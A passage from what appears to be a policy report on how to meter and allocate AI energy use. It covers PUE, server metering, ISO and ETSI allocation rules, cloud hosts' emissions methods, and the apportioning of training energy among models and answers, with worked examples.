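The last point could matter more than it seems, since a building that Google does not operate may have a much higher PUE than Google's own buildings. Vahdat and Dean warn in footnotes that the analysis describes a single point in time and that no independent third party has verified it. An outsider could check the arithmetic in the paper but not the power readings or the prompt counts.

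Even so, the paper is a much better template for disclosure than a number alone. Its method could also produce a total for the year, because Google had the energy use of every machine assigned to the app before dividing it by the number of prompts, but it published neither figure.

Writers were still relying on the 2025 figures in late 2026. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) uses Google's 0.24 watt-hours and OpenAI's 0.34 for an ordinary chatbot answer. Google's figure dates from May 2025 and may be badly out of date, given the 33-fold fall in the year before. The September 2026 version of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models by comparing their performance with that of open models on known hardware.

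### The limits of PUE

Every method that meters below the utility connection has to add the building's overhead, normally by multiplying by PUE. This works if the PUE is for the same building and period as the metered electricity. Ebert and colleagues cite a worldwide average of 1.58 for 2023, Sustainable AI Group uses a US average of 1.45 by default, and Google gives 1.09 for its own fleet. Google's machines used 0.22 watt-hours per median prompt before overhead. An outsider who knew this figure but applied the US average would get 0.32 watt-hours, a third more than Google's 0.24.

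Averages within one company can mislead too. Suppose a campus has a new AI hall with a PUE of 1.1 and an old hall with a PUE of 1.5, and the computers in each use the same amount of electricity. The campus PUE is 1.3. If a provider's servers in the new hall use 10,000 MWh a year, their true total is 11,000 MWh, but the campus average gives 13,000 MWh. A fleet average could understate the total for a provider whose servers are in the company's least efficient building. Elsworth and colleagues use campus-level values, which are better than one value for the whole fleet but still average the buildings on each campus.

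PUE also changes over time, because cooling usually takes more electricity in hot weather. An annual average works well for the annual total of a chatbot with steady use, but less well for a training run of a few months. In the earlier example, the provider's servers used 7,000 MWh for the final training run, and a PUE of 1.2 brought the total to 8,400 MWh. If 1.2 is the annual average but the run took place in a summer when the PUE was 1.3, the total was 9,100 MWh. Hourly PUE would solve this, provided the host keeps hourly electricity records for both the building and its computing equipment.

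Part of the overhead stays the same however hard the computers work. Suppose a building needs a constant 1 megawatt (MW) for cooling and other overhead. If more efficient servers cut the computers' draw from 10 MW to 8, the building's total falls from 11 MW to 9, but its PUE rises from 1.10 to 1.13. Anyone who judged the data centre by its PUE would conclude that it had become less efficient.

Another weakness of PUE is that operators can change it by moving equipment between the computing and overhead categories. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, while fans in the room count as overhead. The 1,406-watt server described above would need 1,687 watts in a building with a PUE of 1.2. Suppose the operator removes the server's fans, which draw 133 watts, and the building's cooling system does the same work with 60 watts. The total falls to 1,614 watts, but the PUE rises to 1.27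 because the server now draws only 1,273 watts. An operator could also lower its PUE without saving any electricity by moving cooling from the room into the servers. Power conversion creates the same problem, because losses in a server's power supply count as computing, while those in a central converter for the whole room can count as overhead.

The calculation still works if the server reading and the PUE come from the same place and use the same boundary between computing equipment and overhead. In the example, 1,273 watts times 1.27 gives the correct total, apart from rounding. Multiplying by the old PUE of 1.2 gives 1,528 watts, which is 5 per cent too low. The worst mistake would be to multiply an accelerator reading by PUE, as if accelerators were the only computing equipment. For the original server, this gives 785 × 1.2 = 942 watts, little more than half the true figure.

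### The case for metering whole servers

Ebert and colleagues recommend that providers add up the electricity consumed by all the servers they use and report the PUE separately. They reject accelerator readings because these omit too much, and readings for the whole data centre because these mix the efficiency of the model with that of the building. With both numbers, a reader can calculate total energy use and see whether a provider reduced it by improving its model or by moving to a more efficient data centre.

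Metering whole servers also removes an incentive to move computation from accelerators to ordinary processors. If only accelerators counted, a provider could lower its reported figure this way even if total electricity use rose. This could plausibly happen with agents, whose tools already run largely on ordinary processors.

Ebert and colleagues would accept a rack or room meter instead of one on every server, as long as it covers only the provider's own computation. This makes the rule easier to follow. In a 2023 industry survey they cite, 66 per cent of data centres could track power at least by rack, but only about a third could collect it for individual servers and match it to their equipment lists. Almost half of the respondents worldwide expected to need a year or less to install such a system. Installation was probably easier than average for the companies that train and serve the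 largest models, because electricity is one of their main costs.

A law would have to specify whether to measure the electricity entering or leaving the server's power supply. In the server described above, the supply lost about 50 of the 1,406 watts in converting the current. Only a meter on the input side would include this loss. Multiplying an output-side reading by PUE would not add it back, because PUE counts the loss as part of the computing equipment's own use.

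The strongest objection to metering whole servers is that several jobs may share one machine. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* found that a server's reading can be wildly wrong for one of those jobs. Large providers usually reserve whole machines for a model, at least for a time, so they can match machines to models hour by hour, as Google did. If a customer rents only one of a server's eight accelerators, the server's reading has to be divided to estimate that customer's share.

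### When to accept an estimate

Small providers that rent cloud machines often can't get electricity readings from the servers. Ebert and colleagues would let them use estimates, but only where measurements are unavailable. They worry that large providers would otherwise choose estimates to keep their real figures secret, since the AI Act doesn't clearly give measurements priority over estimates.

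The small amounts of energy involved also support leniency. Suppose a small company fine-tunes a model for 200 hours on a rented server with a maximum draw of 10 kilowatts. It would report 2 MWh. If the true figure were 40 per cent lower, the error would be 0.8 MWh. A 1 per cent error in the 8,400 MWh training run would be 84 MWh, about a hundred times as much. This argument depends on the amount of energy rather than the size of the company. A start-up with thirty employees can rent thousands of accelerators, and it should then have to get readings from its host.

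Ebert and colleagues suggest estimating energy from running time and the manufacturer's figure for peak power. This should give an upper limit, but only if the figure covers the whole server. The two accelerators in *Where Does the Energy Go?* have a maximum of 600 watts each, or 1,200 together, but the server drew 1,406 watts. Adding the processors' rated 660 watts gives 1,860, which is above the measured value. Such a rule would encourage companies to ask for real readings, because a measurement would nearly always lower their reported energy.

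Power use can be estimated more precisely for training. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 tests on six types of accelerator and predicted power from the share of the chip's maximum computing speed that the training run achieved. With one formula for each type of chip, the average error ranged from 3.5 to 13.7 per cent. With a separate formula for each number format and batch size (the number of examples a chip processes together), it fell to about 1 per cent. These results are for single accelerators, so they exclude the rest of the server and the communication between chips in a large training run.

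The method is much less suitable for inference. When Enskat and Wiesner reduced the batch from 128 examples to one, the share of maximum speed fell by a factor of 36 to 72, but power fell by half at most. The chips spent more of their time waiting for data from memory, as they do in text generation. An estimate that assumed power falls in proportion to computation would therefore be far too low. The "utilisation" percentage that monitoring software displays is not a safe basis for an estimate either, because on the AMD chip tested it stood at 100 per cent under any sustained load. For a chatbot on rented machines, multiplying running time by the server's maximum power is cruder but less likely to understate electricity use.

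## Dividing shared machines and buildings among services

A server's meter measures the server's total energy use. If two customers' requests ran on it in the same hour, someone has to choose a rule for dividing that total between them. In the example below, one customer's share ranges from 1,200 to 4,500 watt-hours, depending on the rule.

### The order of preference in ISO 14044

ISO 14044 sets out three steps for a process that several products share, and ETSI repeats them in L.1410. The analyst should first try to avoid allocation, either by splitting the process into parts and measuring each separately or by widening the system to include all the products. If a chatbot and a video service run on different servers with their own meters, the analyst can measure each service without dividing anything. A provider in effect widens the system when it reports one annual total for all the requests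 its model handled.

If neither works, the analyst divides the energy by a physical relationship. According to *Reviewing ISO compliant multifunctionality practices in environmental life cycle modeling* (2020), the split should reflect how inputs change when the amount of each product changes. The office printer's toner is easy to divide this way because printing more pages uses more toner, but its standby electricity is harder because it stays the same however many pages each department prints. As a last resort, the analyst uses another relationship, such as price.

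Widening the system can make reported electricity use too low when a by-product is useful. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* describes products that always come in the same fixed proportion, so analysts can't use a physical relationship to divide the environmental burdens between them. Analysts then often subtract a credit for the by-product's benefit. A data centre that sells its waste heat comes close to this case, since nearly all the electricity its computers use turns into heat. If it uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and delivers 30 to nearby homes as heat, it could claim a full credit and report 70, although the grid still had to supply 100. A law about electricity use should rule out such credits and require the heat to be reported separately.

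The order of preference among allocation methods is also not fully settled. In the British edition of the amended standard, ISO (2020), the UK's committee of experts warns that readers could take a new annex on allocation to rank the methods differently from the main text. A law that simply told providers to "allocate according to ISO 14044" would leave that dispute unresolved.

### Buildings, networks and storage

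L.1410 turns the three steps into rules for particular facilities. Factories should divide their energy among products in proportion to a relevant physical quantity: board area for circuit boards, the area of working chips for integrated circuits, and mass for most other parts. They may use price if they lack the physical data.

ETSI divides a data centre among services by the number of subscriptions and users, or by the amount of data or transactions. This may work for similar services, but it works poorly for AI. Suppose a building hosts an email service with nine million users and a chatbot with one million, and the chatbot's servers use 60 per cent of the electricity. Dividing by users would give the chatbot a 10 per cent share. Dividing by data could give it even less, because text takes up little space.

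L.1801 has a better rule, under which ETSI requires analysts of AI systems to divide shared infrastructure by how much each system uses it, measured for example by energy or time. A law that copied both standards would have to state that this rule takes priority.

The building's cooling and other overhead can then follow the energy of the computers, which is what multiplying by PUE does.

For data transmission, L.1801 sets each service's share by data volume. Much network equipment draws nearly the same power whether or not it is busy, so L.1410 favours data traffic only where traffic strongly affects energy use, and otherwise the time a service is active. It also warns that averages per unit of data can be unrealistic at low or high traffic. Suppose a network link always draws 1,000 watts, and a chatbot accounts for 1 per cent of its traffic and a video service for the rest. By volume, the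 chatbot's share is 10 watts. If the video service moves to another link, the chatbot's share rises to 1,000 watts, although it sends the same text as before.

L.1801 divides storage by volume too, while taking the characteristics of the equipment into account. Dividing by volume works well within each type of storage but not across types, because a petabyte of old training data on tape uses almost no electricity between readings, while a petabyte of saved chats on hard disks uses electricity all year.

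### Reading, writing and reusing text

The two standards' allocation rules do not mention batches, in which a server processes many requests together, or caches of text it has already processed. To divide a server's energy sensibly, a provider has to know why some tokens take more energy than others.

A model processes a prompt much more efficiently than it generates an answer. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it fetches the model's parameters from memory. Each token of the answer depends on the ones before it, so the model has to generate them one at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each one.

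Batching reduces this waste. If a server generates the next token of 50 answers in one pass, the 50 tokens share one fetch. Even so, according to estimates in Bahi's database, a million generated tokens use 1,950 watt-hours, five times the 390 watt-hours used by a million tokens of fresh prompt.

Cached text takes less energy than new text because the model doesn't have to process it again. But the server has to keep the stored results in memory or load them from storage, and the model reads them for every new token it generates.

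Suppose 100 employees each ask a chatbot one question about the same 100,000-token manual. At 390 watt-hours per million tokens, the first reading takes 39 watt-hours. If reusing the stored text takes a tenth as much energy, which is within the range Hausfather tried, each later question takes 3.9 watt-hours. The provider could assign the full 39 watt-hours to whoever asked first, or divide the total evenly, at about 4.3 watt-hours per question. Dividing it evenly seems fairer, since the server keeps the text for everyone. The choice doesn't affect the total, but it would matter if the employees worked for different departments that each reported their own energy use.

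### One server and two customers

Here is an invented example. In one hour, a server uses 6,000 watt-hours, before building overhead, and answers requests from two customers:

- A law firm sends 500 contracts of 11,500 tokens each and gets back summaries of 500 tokens.
- A web shop sends 2,000 notes of 125 tokens each and gets back product descriptions of 875 tokens.

The server spends 3 minutes on every million prompt tokens and 21 minutes on every million answer tokens, so the two customers together keep it busy for exactly an hour. At 100 watt-hours a minute, it uses 300 watt-hours per million prompt tokens and 2,100 per million answer tokens, fairly close to the estimates in Bahi's database. The provider charges $2 per million prompt tokens and $10 per million answer tokens.

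| Energy divided by | Law firm (Wh) | Web shop (Wh) | Per contract (Wh) | Per description (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 1,200 | 4,800 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Number of tokens | 4,500 | 1,500 | 9.0 | 0.75 |
| Accelerator time | 2,250 | 3,750 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Price | 2,625 | 3,375 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Dividing by requests ignores the length of the contracts. Dividing by tokens ignores the difference between reading and writing, so the law firm's share is twice what it would be by accelerator time. Requests and tokens are both physical quantities, so a provider could claim that either satisfies ISO's second step. But accelerator time tracks energy use much more closely, because it rises with how much text the server reads and writes.

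Dividing the energy by price gives a similar result to dividing it by time here only because prices roughly reflect the work involved. If the provider halved its price for answers to attract customers, the law firm's share would rise from 2,625 to 3,477 watt-hours, even if the server did the same work.

The provider also has to count shared time only once. Fifty answers that each take 20 seconds in the same batch use 20 seconds of the server's time, not 1,000. A batch's energy can't be fully divided according to how much each answer causes, because fetching the parameters takes the same energy for 49 answers as for 50. Giving each token in the pass an equal share is therefore a convention, though a reasonable one.

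L.1801 allows division by energy as well as by time, and the two methods can give different shares. Chips usually draw more power while reading prompts than while writing answers, because they often wait for data from memory while writing. Suppose the server draws 8,100 watts while reading and 5,100 while writing, and still uses 6,000 watt-hours in the hour. The law firm's share is then 2,775 watt-hours, 23 per cent more than by time alone.

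Energy is the better basis, but a meter can't separate the energy used by requests that run together, and many servers process pieces of prompts and answers in the same pass. A provider could instead run a test to measure the energy used per million fresh, cached and generated tokens. It could then multiply the year's token counts by those three figures and scale the results so that they add up to the metered total.

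Whatever the rule, both customers have to use it. If each could choose its own, the law firm would report 1,200 watt-hours and the web shop 1,500, and more than half of the server's energy would go unreported. ETSI prevents this by requiring one allocation method for all products of a shared process.

A law could avoid most of this work by requiring only an annual total for each model. When a server runs a single model, all its requests count towards the same total. The provider would need to weight requests only if several models shared a server, or if it had to report chat, reasoning and agents separately.

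### Who should carry the reserve

The energy used by idle machines is harder to divide because there are no requests to count. Google's figure for the Gemini app includes the energy that machines assigned to its models use while idle, but a provider may also keep spare machines for several models at once.

Suppose two models share reserve servers that use 10 MWh in a month while idle. The first model normally needs 60 servers and the second 20, but each sometimes needs as many as 70. If the provider divides the reserve's energy by normal use, the first model is assigned 7.5 MWh and the second 2.5 MWh. If it divides the energy by the extra servers each model may need (10 for the first and 50 for the second), the first is assigned 1.7 MWh and the second 8.3 MWh.

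The second method is closer to ISO's idea of a physical cause, since the reserve exists mainly because demand for the second model is uneven. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's guidance for the computing sector, which Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025) quotes, assigns equipment that "serves as reserve capacity for a service" to that service and its users, but it does not specify how two services should split a reserve.

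Dividing by normal use has the advantage that an auditor can check it against records. Expected peaks are forecasts, and a provider could attribute most of its reserve to an experimental model that it doesn't have to report. A law could replace these forecasts with the highest number of servers each model actually needed during the year. Any reserve not held for a particular model could then be divided according to normal use.

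The same problem arises between a host and its customers. A provider that leases servers for a year has their idle time in its own records. If it rents them by the hour, the host keeps the spare machines, and the provider's figure will omit their energy unless the host passes on a share.

### How cloud hosts divide their emissions

Google, Amazon and Microsoft divide their data centres' emissions among customers and report the results, and AI providers that rent machines might look to these reports for figures. The methods appear in Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*, an Amazon document, and two Microsoft documents, *A new approach for Scope 3 emissions transparency* (2021) and the more recent *Calculation methodology for Azure emissions*.

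| Host | Machines at work | Unused capacity | Where price comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Each service's use of ordinary processors, hour by hour | Computing resources reserved, whether or not the service uses them | Internal charges between services that lack usage data; list prices of products within a service |
| Amazon | Planned power of each rack, then each service's use of the racks | Users of the same racks, in proportion to use | Revenue before discounts, for services without racks of their own |
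| Microsoft | Each customer's share of usage in a region | A proportionate share, included in usage | Usage was a cost measure without discounts in 2021 |

In a recent description, Microsoft defines usage as a sum of computing, storage and data transfer, and notes that this may differ from the usage it bills for. Microsoft gives no weights for adding hours of computing to gigabytes of storage, so a customer cannot reproduce the result.

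Google's method starts from hourly power readings for each machine, which is a good basis. When several services share a machine, the method divides the machine's active power according to each service's CPU use. This could give misleading results for an AI server, where accelerators use most of the electricity.

A later stage divides emissions within each service and location among products in proportion to their list prices. If two models used the same energy per token but one had twice the list price, each of its tokens would be assigned twice the emissions. Internal charges can also change the results. According to Google Cloud's *Release notes* (2026), the emissions reported for its Kubernetes Engine, a service for managing software on many machines, fell in February 2024 because Google had changed how it allocated internal costs.

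*Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), Google's paper on allocating emissions, notes that many teams and products share the same machines and that Google's own staff use the products it sells, both of which complicate the allocation. For example, Google's software archive runs on its storage service, so Google must assign some of the storage energy to the archive before dividing it among the archive's customers.

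Before the January 2026 data, Google Cloud's customer reports also left out some of the emissions from running AI models. Google now assigns these emissions to the services that use the models, mainly Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI. It spreads them across all the products within each service, so a customer could be assigned some for a Vertex AI product that involves no model inference.

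Amazon divides the emissions of a group of data centres by planned power draw, the average draw it expects from a rack at peak times. Suppose an AI rack has a planned draw of 40 kilowatts but averages 20, and a storage rack has a planned draw of 10 but averages 9. The AI rack would get 80 per cent of the emissions, although it used 69 per cent of the electricity.

Amazon also has a rule for racks and regions less than a year old. If customers use them less than older ones of the same kind, Amazon spreads the extra emissions across everyone who uses that type of rack worldwide. This keeps the first customers in a new data centre from being assigned a very large footprint. But when a host is adding AI servers quickly, a large share of those servers' idle energy may be assigned to customers in other countries.

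Dividing emissions by revenue can give an account a negative share, which dividing them by metered energy could not do. In April 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), corrected an error in how it handled discounts and cancellations that had given a few accounts negative emissions. The error affected fewer than one account in 10,000.

These reports are therefore a poor source for an energy disclosure. They give emissions, and Google offers energy data only to customers in a private preview. Trellis' *Amazon opens up its cloud emissions data* (2026) reports that Amazon's new reporting console had no figures specific to its AI services at launch. A provider that rents whole servers would do better to get the servers' meter readings from the host and add a share of the reserve.

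### What a law can copy and what it must choose

Amazon and Google Cloud both check that their customers' shares add up to the total, and Amazon redistributes any remainder. This check is worth copying, and a law could adopt it unchanged, along with ISO's preference for separate measurement and ETSI's requirement of one method for everyone who shares a process.

The standards leave several other choices open. ETSI recommends that analysts test alternative methods and compare the results, which is useful in a study but gives a company several figures to choose from. A legislator would have to decide whether to divide servers among services by energy or by time, and set a fallback for companies that can't use the better method. The legislator would also have to specify whether to divide reserve capacity according to peak or normal use.

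ISO permits allocation by price only when physical relationships cannot be used, which is rarely the case for rented accelerators. Hosts commonly charge for these machines by the hour, so invoices usually list the time used as well as the price.

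## Assigning training energy to models and answers

A provider that wants to assign each answer a share of the model's training energy has to choose that share before it knows how many answers the model will produce. By contrast, a host can divide a server's electricity among requests at the end of the hour, after counting them.

Training resembles manufacture because the provider uses most of the energy once, before anybody can use the product. That is why L.1801 places initial training in the production stage. For manufactured goods, analysts routinely divide the energy used in production by the product's lifetime output. If making the office printer took 300 kWh and it prints 30,000 pages a year for five years, each page's share is 2 watt-hours.

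Dividing manufacturing energy by lifetime output works for printers because their parts wear out after a fairly predictable number of pages, and a second printer takes about as much energy to make as the first. A model's parameters don't wear out, and the provider retires the model when a better one is available, which might take three months or three years. Copying the parameters to another server uses almost no energy, so the number of answers can double without more training. Developers also build new models from old ones.

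### The rule for foundation models

Under L.1801, ETSI tells analysts to divide a foundation model's embodied and pre-training impacts according to how much inference they expect and how many models developers have derived from it, if those figures are available. For a widely used model, analysts should look for the best estimates in the literature or other secondary data and document their assumptions. If a smaller, specialised model is an input to another model, they should divide its impacts by the estimated inference volume of the later models that use it.

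The standard also acknowledges that the rule is uncertain. One note advises caution because the growing number of AI users will significantly affect the volume of inference. Another suggests considering a model's downloads and age, and says further guidance would help.

The rule doesn't specify how to combine inference volume with the number of models. Suppose a model took 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to train and other companies adapted it into four derived models. The original gives 900 billion answers and the derived models give 25 billion each. Dividing the training energy in proportion to answers assigns 45 GWh to the original and 1.25 GWh to each derived model. Dividing it equally among the five models assigns 10 GWh to each. Inference volume seems the better basis, since an equal split gives a model that nobody uses the same share as a popular one.

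Naming pre-training but not post-training is another weak point. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems. ETSI's broad definition of "embodied" probably covers both stages, but a law should name them both.

### Fifty gigawatt-hours and an unknown number of answers

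Suppose training a model used 50 GWh and serving each answer uses 0.24 watt-hours, the same as Google's figure for the median text prompt.

| Answers over the model's life | Training per answer (Wh) | Serving per answer (Wh) | Total (Wh) | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 68% |
| 208 billion | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 17% |
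| 10 trillion | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.245 | 2% |

The training run and the machines are the same in every row. The provider would cut its reported total per answer by 61 per cent by forecasting a trillion answers instead of 100 billion. A competitor that trained an equally good model with half the energy but forecast only 100 billion answers would have to report 0.49 watt-hours per answer, and would look much worse than the first provider, which would report 0.29.

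Even a forecast made in good faith can be very wrong. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)). Not all of the new capacity went to answering questions, but a forecast from early 2024 could easily have been several times too low by the end of 2025.

"Inference volume" could also mean answers, tokens or energy. Dividing by answers assigns the same 0.05 watt-hours of training energy to a greeting and a long coding task. The provider could instead divide training energy in proportion to serving energy. If a trillion answers use 0.24 watt-hours each, or 240 GWh in total, training would add 21 per cent to the energy each request uses. A short answer would still get 0.05 watt-hours, but an agent task that uses 150 watt-hours would get 31 watt-hours. That seems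 fairer to people who ask short questions. But a customer on an inefficient server would get a larger share of the training energy than one on an efficient server, although both use the same model.

Each of these divisions is a convention, like the division of the printer's standby electricity, because producing one more answer requires no more training. Over the longer term, expected use does affect training energy, because developers train larger models when they expect more people to use them.

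### Four ways to report training

Suppose the provider in the example forecasts a trillion answers over two years, but the model gives 200 billion in its first year and 50 billion in its second, and then the provider retires it.

| Method | Added to each answer in year 1 | Added to each answer in year 2 | Training energy accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a separate total | Nothing | Nothing | 50 GWh |
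| Spread over forecast use | 0.05 Wh | 0.05 Wh | 12.5 GWh |
| Spread over actual use, with yearly correction | 0.25 Wh, later corrected to 0.20 Wh | 0.20 Wh | 50 GWh |
| Charge to the first year | 0.25 Wh | Nothing | 50 GWh |

Reporting training energy as a separate total requires no forecast. The provider or its host can meter the electricity, and a regulator can add up the totals of different companies. This approach also fits L.1801, which requires analysts to report training separately. But a customer who compares two chatbots by energy per answer will not notice if one uses less serving energy because it had much more training. A training run that lasts from October to March would also be split between two annual reports, so the provider would need to give a total for the model as well.

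Kim and colleagues describe spreading training emissions over all anticipated requests as one possible way to compare products or policies. Its great advantage is that a provider can publish a complete figure on the day of release, when buyers are choosing. But in the example, three quarters of the training energy is never assigned to any answer. If the model had instead given two trillion answers, the shares would have added up to 100 GWh, twice what the provider used in training. The provider benefits from a high forecast, and a regulator would find it hard to show that a forecast was dishonest, even after it turned out wrong.

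If the shares are based on actual use, the provider divides the 50 GWh by the number of answers so far and recalculates each year. The shares always add up to the correct total, but customers who used the first figure in their own reports have to correct them, and the figure falls every year even if the service becomes no more efficient. New models also look inefficient. After a month and 10 billion answers, each answer's share would be 5 watt-hours, which might lead a buyer to stay with an older model that is actually less efficient.

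Assigning all the training energy to the first calendar year is simple, and nobody has to correct the figure later. But if the provider released the model on 1 December and gave those 10 billion answers by New Year, each would get 5 watt-hours of training energy, and answers from January onwards would get none. Delaying the release by a month would greatly change the figure per answer.

The separate training total is the best starting point for a legal duty. Readers can calculate any of the other figures from that total and the number of answers each year, but they cannot recover the total from a per-answer figure without knowing the forecast used to calculate it. Providers could still publish a combined figure for buyers if they stated the number of answers it assumes.

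### How much computing goes to final training runs

The usefulness of a training total depends on how training is defined, because the final run that produces a released model is a small part of a developer's computing. Companies rarely publish how they use their computing, so most of the evidence is about spending.

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
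| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of its computing | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents for investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The inference figure probably excludes Microsoft's use of OpenAI models in its own products. For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI relied on reporting by *The Information*. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

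In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and training spending that went to the final runs of released models. It was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that had recently published accounts. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates for the Chinese companies are rough because they depend on assumed prices and on how fully the chips were used. Leaving out MiniMax's video models would lower its share to 12.2 per cent.

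These estimates imply that about 7 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget went to final training runs, 26 per cent to inference and 67 per cent to other research and development. A disclosure that covered only final runs and inference would have left out two thirds of the spending.

These spending figures cover everything a company does in a year, including work on models that customers will use later. They need not contradict the estimate, cited by Kim and colleagues, that inference may account for more than 90 per cent of a language model's computing, because that estimate covers the life of a model. In the invented example, inference makes up 83 per cent of the energy if the model gives a trillion answers, but the provider could still be using far more electricity to develop its next model.

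Spending is also an imperfect guide to electricity use. An idle rented chip usually costs as much per hour as a busy one but draws less power, and chips are idle more of the time during experiments than during final runs. But the difference may be small. For the Olmo 3 models described below, experiments took 82.2 per cent of the chip hours and 80.9 per cent of the chips' energy.

### Experiments and failed runs

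Two research organisations that publish their models have released much more detailed accounts. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the energy that the Allen Institute for AI used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. They multiplied readings from the chips by 1.74 to account for the rest of the equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. The total was about 12.3 GWh, of which final training runs used 1.95 GWh. Experiments and failed runs used about 8.3 GWh and synthetic data about 2 GWh, as calculated from the published emissions.

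Experiments made up 68.5 per cent of the computing for pre-training but more than 90 per cent for every stage of post-training, because each stage has its own settings to test. Morrison and colleagues expect the share to grow as developers add stages. They compare the current share with about 50 per cent in their group's earlier study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025). According to that study's abstract, however, development had about 50 per cent of the impact of training, which would make it a third of the combined total. The share has risen steeply on either reading, but to avoid this ambiguity, a law that requires a percentage has to specify what it is a percentage of.

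*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses internal logs from Kyutai, a French laboratory, for its speech model Moshi. The logs cover 3,534 training runs, not counting those for the language model on which Kyutai built Moshi. Final training took less than 4 per cent of the computing. Design and tuning took 71 per cent, debugging and failed runs almost 14 per cent, and tests for the scientific paper and for safety 11 per cent.

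Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers at least publish a multiplier, the ratio of development to final training. A regulator could not set one multiplier for everybody because the ratio varies widely between models. Developing Olmo 3, including its final runs, took 6.3 times as much energy as the final runs alone. At Kyutai, the ratio was about 6.5 for the fairly standard language model and about 40 for Moshi, whose design was much more novel. If the 50 GWh in the invented example covered only final runs and the provider had the same ratio as Olmo 3, the full total would be 315 GWh. Divided among a trillion answers, that is 0.32 watt-hours each, more than the energy of serving them.

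To limit record-keeping, a provider could meter its large runs individually and report the small ones as a single total. In Moshi's case, 13 per cent of the runs used nearly 89 per cent of the computing.

Dividing the energy used in experiments among models is harder. Suppose a provider abandons a 20 GWh run and later releases two models whose final runs used 40 GWh and 10 GWh. If it divides the failed run in proportion to final training, the models get 16 GWh and 4 GWh. If it divides the run equally, each gets 10 GWh, and the smaller model's total is twice what its final run used. The failed run may have helped engineers build only one of the models, or neither. A provider would avoid this choice by reporting one annual total for all research and training, and it could list the final runs by model so that readers could still compare them.

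### Training that consists of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In the version used for reasoning models, the model writes many trial answers to problems whose solutions a computer can check. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make successful answers more likely. Writing the trial answers is technically inference, and it can run on the same kinds of machines as other inference.

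The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used 98 MWh in its own post-training, 17 times as much as the version that answers without extended reasoning. Generating trial answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, used 87 per cent of this energy. The chips that adjusted the parameters spent about three quarters of their time waiting for new answers.

If a law defined inference as any running of a trained model to produce outputs, about 86 of the 98 MWh would count as inference. The provider would then have to either include energy in its inference total that produced no answers for users, or find a reason to leave it out. The EU Code of Practice form asks only for training energy, so it would then omit those 86 MWh.

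A definition based on purpose works much better. Training would include the computation a provider uses to change a model's parameters or to decide how to change them, as well as the time chips spend waiting during that work. Computation that answers a customer would count as inference, even if the provider later used the conversation as training data. That electricity was already used to produce the answer, so only the later processing of the conversation would count as training.

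### Fine-tuning by another company

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can usually meter or estimate the energy it uses, but the original training may have used thousands of times more. Suppose a small company uses 2 MWh to adapt the 50 GWh model, and 10,000 other models come from the same original. Dividing the original training energy equally would assign each model about 5 MWh, regardless of how many users it had. Dividing it by answers instead, at 0.05 watt-hours each, would assign the company's model 50 kWh if it gave a million answers.

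The company cannot calculate either share without information about other people's models. Including the whole 50 GWh would cause serious double counting. For example, the two larger Olmo 3 models share a base that took 1,515 MWh to train. If each model's figure included all the energy used to train the base, the two figures would add up to about 3,130 MWh, although final training used only about 1,620 MWh. ETSI warns analysts of open models not to count such upstream impacts twice.

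Applying the Code of Practice's rule would be simpler. Under it, a company documents only its own modification and names the original model. Adding up the figures would then count each step once, which would work well for national totals. The rule would be less helpful to a buyer who wants a single number for a fine-tuned model, because that number still depends on how many other models are built on the same original.

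### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The smaller model can use much less energy per answer. Suppose a provider uses 45 GWh to train a teacher that it never releases and 5 GWh to train a small model, which gives a trillion answers. If the provider reports only the small model's training, each answer's share is 0.005 watt-hours. Including the teacher's training raises that to 0.05 watt-hours. The teacher belongs in the provider's training total because the provider trained it to make the product.

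Assigning training energy is harder when the teacher model belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Producing that many would take about 4.4 MWh at the 0.34 watt-hours that Bahi gives for a short answer, or about 61 MWh at 4.7 watt-hours for a reasoning answer. Both amounts are small compared with the energy needed to train a large model.

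The distilled model's share of the teacher's training energy could be very small or large, depending on how the model is classified. Suppose the teacher is the 50 GWh model and gives a trillion answers. If the distilled model's developer is treated as a customer that bought 13 million of those answers, it would be assigned 0.65 MWh. But L.1801 also recommends allocation whenever developers use knowledge transfer to design a new model. If the distilled model counts as a derived model and gives 250 billion answers of its own, it would be assigned a fifth of the teacher's training energy, or 10,000 MWh.

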